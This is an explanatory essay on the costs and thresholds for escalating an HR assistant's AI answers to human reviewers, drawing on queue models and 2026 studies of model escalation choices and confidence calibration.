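*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) criticises earlier work for treating the cost of asking an expert as constant. That can be a large mistake. In the queue model, one more question adds about 2.5 hours of waiting, summed over everyone in the queue, when 8 questions arrive an hour, and about 40 hours when 9.5 arrive. If each hour of waiting costs $1, the cost of reviewing the holiday question rises from $15 to $52.50, and its threshold falls from 96% to 85%. The pregnant worker's threshold hardly changes. When the queue is long, an employer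 should stop reviewing holiday questions, show those answers with a specific warning, and keep its reviewers for messages like hers.

Reviewers may make a similar adjustment on their own, but less wisely. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a reviewer who checks a draft only if it looks risky enough to justify the time. In one calculated example, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, so the level of risk at which the reviewer starts checking rises from about 11% to 33%. More doubtful drafts therefore go through unread as the drafts get worse. This result comes from a model, not workplace data, but managers who have watched a team clear a backlog will probably find it plausible.

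AI drafts can reduce the average time people spend on each case and still make cases wait longer. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per case from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts contain errors that get past review and take a long time to fix later. If one case arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, compared with 33 minutes without AI. An employer that measures only the time spent on a typical draft would record an improvement and miss the longer wait.

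Reviewers reply faster when they share a queue. Two reviewers with separate queues, each receiving 9.5 questions an hour, take two hours to reply on average. With a shared queue, they take about one hour, because neither is idle while questions are waiting.

Reviewers will still miss the deadline for some questions. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the framework requires the system to treat the action as denied. That default is sensible when software is about to dismiss someone, but it would be a bad one for a question about leave, because a denial is the harm that the review should prevent. The assistant should instead show an approved answer with the deadline and the form.

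### Which answers to check first

When reviewers can't read everything, they can also use the formula to decide which answers to read first. Each dollar of review prevents (1 − *p*)*qW*/*R* dollars of loss. At 90% accuracy and a 70% catch rate, a dollar spent on the payday question prevents 9 cents of loss, compared with $2.33 for the holiday question and about $58 for the pregnant worker's message.

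Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They ordered one queue by how likely each answer was to be wrong, and the other also by how serious the error was and how easily someone could fix it from the evidence. The first 20% of each queue contained about 40% of the wrong answers. By reviewing that 20%, reviewers could fix 12% of all the wrong answers with the first queue and 28% with the second. These are simulated results, because the study used fixed rules rather than real reviewers to determine which errors were repairable.

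The second queue left out every answer that applied a finding too broadly, because such errors are hard to fix. "You can't take leave before 12 months" makes this error by applying the FMLA's limit to all leave. Park and colleagues rated severity from 1 to 3, so a serious error could count for at most three times as much as a minor one. If costs were measured in dollars, the pregnant worker's message would stay at the top even if reviewers caught only 31% of the errors in such answers.

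### Can a model choose when to escalate?

An employer could tell the model what errors and reviews cost and let it decide when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone preferred. Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it.

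The researchers then estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%, although both come from OpenAI. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would have escalated most of their predictions even if every one had been right. Thresholds didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

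None of these thresholds is wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% if it costs about 11 times as much. But an employer that replaced one model with another could double or halve its reviewers' workload without changing any setting.

The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was up to 38 points too low for some loans and up to 27 points too high for some comments. An HR assistant could also look well calibrated overall while overestimating its accuracy on leave questions and underestimating it on payslip questions.

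Some models did better when told the penalties for a wrong prediction and for an escalation. In this test, the penalty for a wrong prediction was four times the penalty for an escalation, so a model should have escalated when its chance of being right was below 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
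| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, write out the expected cost and then choose. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. But it hadn't learned to judge its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

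Nobody gives an HR assistant such a hint in normal use. An employer would do better to measure *p* for each type of question in its own tests and apply the threshold in ordinary software, which gets the arithmetic right every time and stays the same when the model changes.

### A saving that mostly disappears

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to decide when the main model's answer should go to a person. It predicted whether the answer was right from the probabilities the main model gave its possible answers, the main model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. The task was content moderation, such as deciding whether a post contains hate speech. A human review cost about 64% as much as an error.

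In the main result, GPT-4o-mini made about 900 text decisions and got 150 wrong. Trusting every answer would have cost $127. With the best simple measure of confidence, the system sent 331 decisions to a person, at an expected cost of $132. With the second model, it sent 148, at a cost of $38.

The $38 can't be the full cost. If 150 errors cost $127, each error costs about 85 cents and each review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone cost $80. The published formula leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers catch, then subtracts that cost again as a saving. Based on the published figures, the second model sent about 100 of the 150 errors to reviewers. If each error is counted only once, the total is about $123, compared with $219 for the simple measure and $127 for no review.

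The second model was still an improvement, since it found nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it barely beat having no reviewers, because a review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong, and about 68% were. Even this small gain assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. On a second dataset, of short videos, the method saved nothing compared with the simple measures for three of the nine models.

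Moderation is closer to the payday question than to the pregnant worker's, where the burden of review is tiny compared with the harm of an error. The flags may be the most useful part for HR. A reviewer can look up a start date the assistant lacks, but if the handbook doesn't cover the question, someone should rewrite the handbook. Bachar and colleagues send the two kinds of case to different people for this reason.

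### Do newer models know when they are wrong?

Neither study used HR questions, and both tested older models. Newer models are more accurate, but their confidence is still an unreliable guide to *p*.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, the models were right 83% to 89% of the time. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, accuracy fell to between 68% and 81%. With this full folder, the models did well on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but got only 38% to 71% right when a question needed five. According to Sánchez, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Answering the pregnant worker's question also takes five look-ups: her start date, her expected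 leave date, the FMLA rule, the PWFA and the company's accommodation procedure.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test. It is also a small, cheap model, the kind that an employer might choose for a busy chat window.

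A model's confidence can be badly wrong on problems at the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Leave law is much easier than unsolved geometry, but an HR assistant's confidence is also least trustworthy on questions that combine several laws.

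A model's confidence still gives some indication of whether it is right. Li and colleagues asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. When GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident, it was wrong only 3.5% of the time on one set of questions and 2% on another. A similar error rate would be acceptable for the holiday question but not for the pregnant worker's. These confident errors also made up 41% and 25% of all its errors on the two sets, and sending only judgments below 90% confidence to a person would have missed all of them.

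A score based on evidence can be better than the model's own confidence for choosing which answers a person should review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured how many patients' records clinicians had to review before the remaining error rate fell to 5%. They had to review 82% if they picked records at random, 62% if they started with those in which the model was least confident, and 45% if they used a score based on the evidence in the records. The 80-hour check on FMLA eligibility is similar because it relies on payroll data rather than the assistant's confidence.

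An employer has to set the threshold on its own questions, whatever score it uses. Li and colleagues paired a cheap model with GPT-6 Astra and looked for the threshold at which the pair came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. The cheap model could answer every question in one set, but it had to pass 11% of a second set and 90% of a third to GPT-6 Astra. About 100 labelled examples were enough to choose a reasonably safe threshold, as long as the researchers allowed for the small sample. Doing so cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. An HR department could label 100 questions about leave in a few days.

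### What the formula leaves out

Messages that may give the employer notice, such as the pregnant worker's, have to reach a person even if the AI's answer is accurate. For these messages, the formula can be used only to decide whether the answer should wait for a reviewer. It also overstates the extra work of review, because HR has to open her file anyway and checking the draft then takes only a few more minutes.

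Rare, very large losses are hard to price. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a $2 million loss. That alone makes *W* $2,000, and a $15 review is worthwhile when accuracy is below 98.9%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, *W* is $200 and the threshold is 89%. No employer has enough lawsuits to tell these rates apart. Several losses may also occur at once if the assistant repeats a mistake. For answers that could lead to such a loss, a fixed rule, such as "a person approves every answer that tells someone they don't qualify", is safer than relying on an estimate of *W*.

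The hardest question is whose costs to count. Suppose a wrong "no" about leave costs an employee $20,000 in lost pay, but only one such employee in 50 sues and wins $50,000. The employer's average loss is $1,000, so a $60 review is worth paying for only if the assistant is right less than 91% of the time. If the employee's loss is included, *W* is around $20,000 and the threshold rises to 99.6%. An employer whose assistant is 95% accurate would therefore send the answer to a reviewer only if it counted the employee's loss.

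The gap can be wider for benefit plans in states where members can't recover their losses, because a calculation based on the plan's own costs would almost never justify a reviewer there. But the plan's fiduciaries have a duty to the members, so they can hardly leave the members' losses out of the calculation.

Delay also mostly affects the employee. The $2.50 in the holiday example might be a reasonable figure for an afternoon's wait, but *R* is far higher if the reply comes after a deadline, as it could for the new parent enrolling a baby.

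An employer can calculate whether human review is worthwhile twice, once counting only its own costs and once counting everyone's. If the results differ, the employer would save money by letting employees bear the risk, and someone senior should have to approve that in writing.
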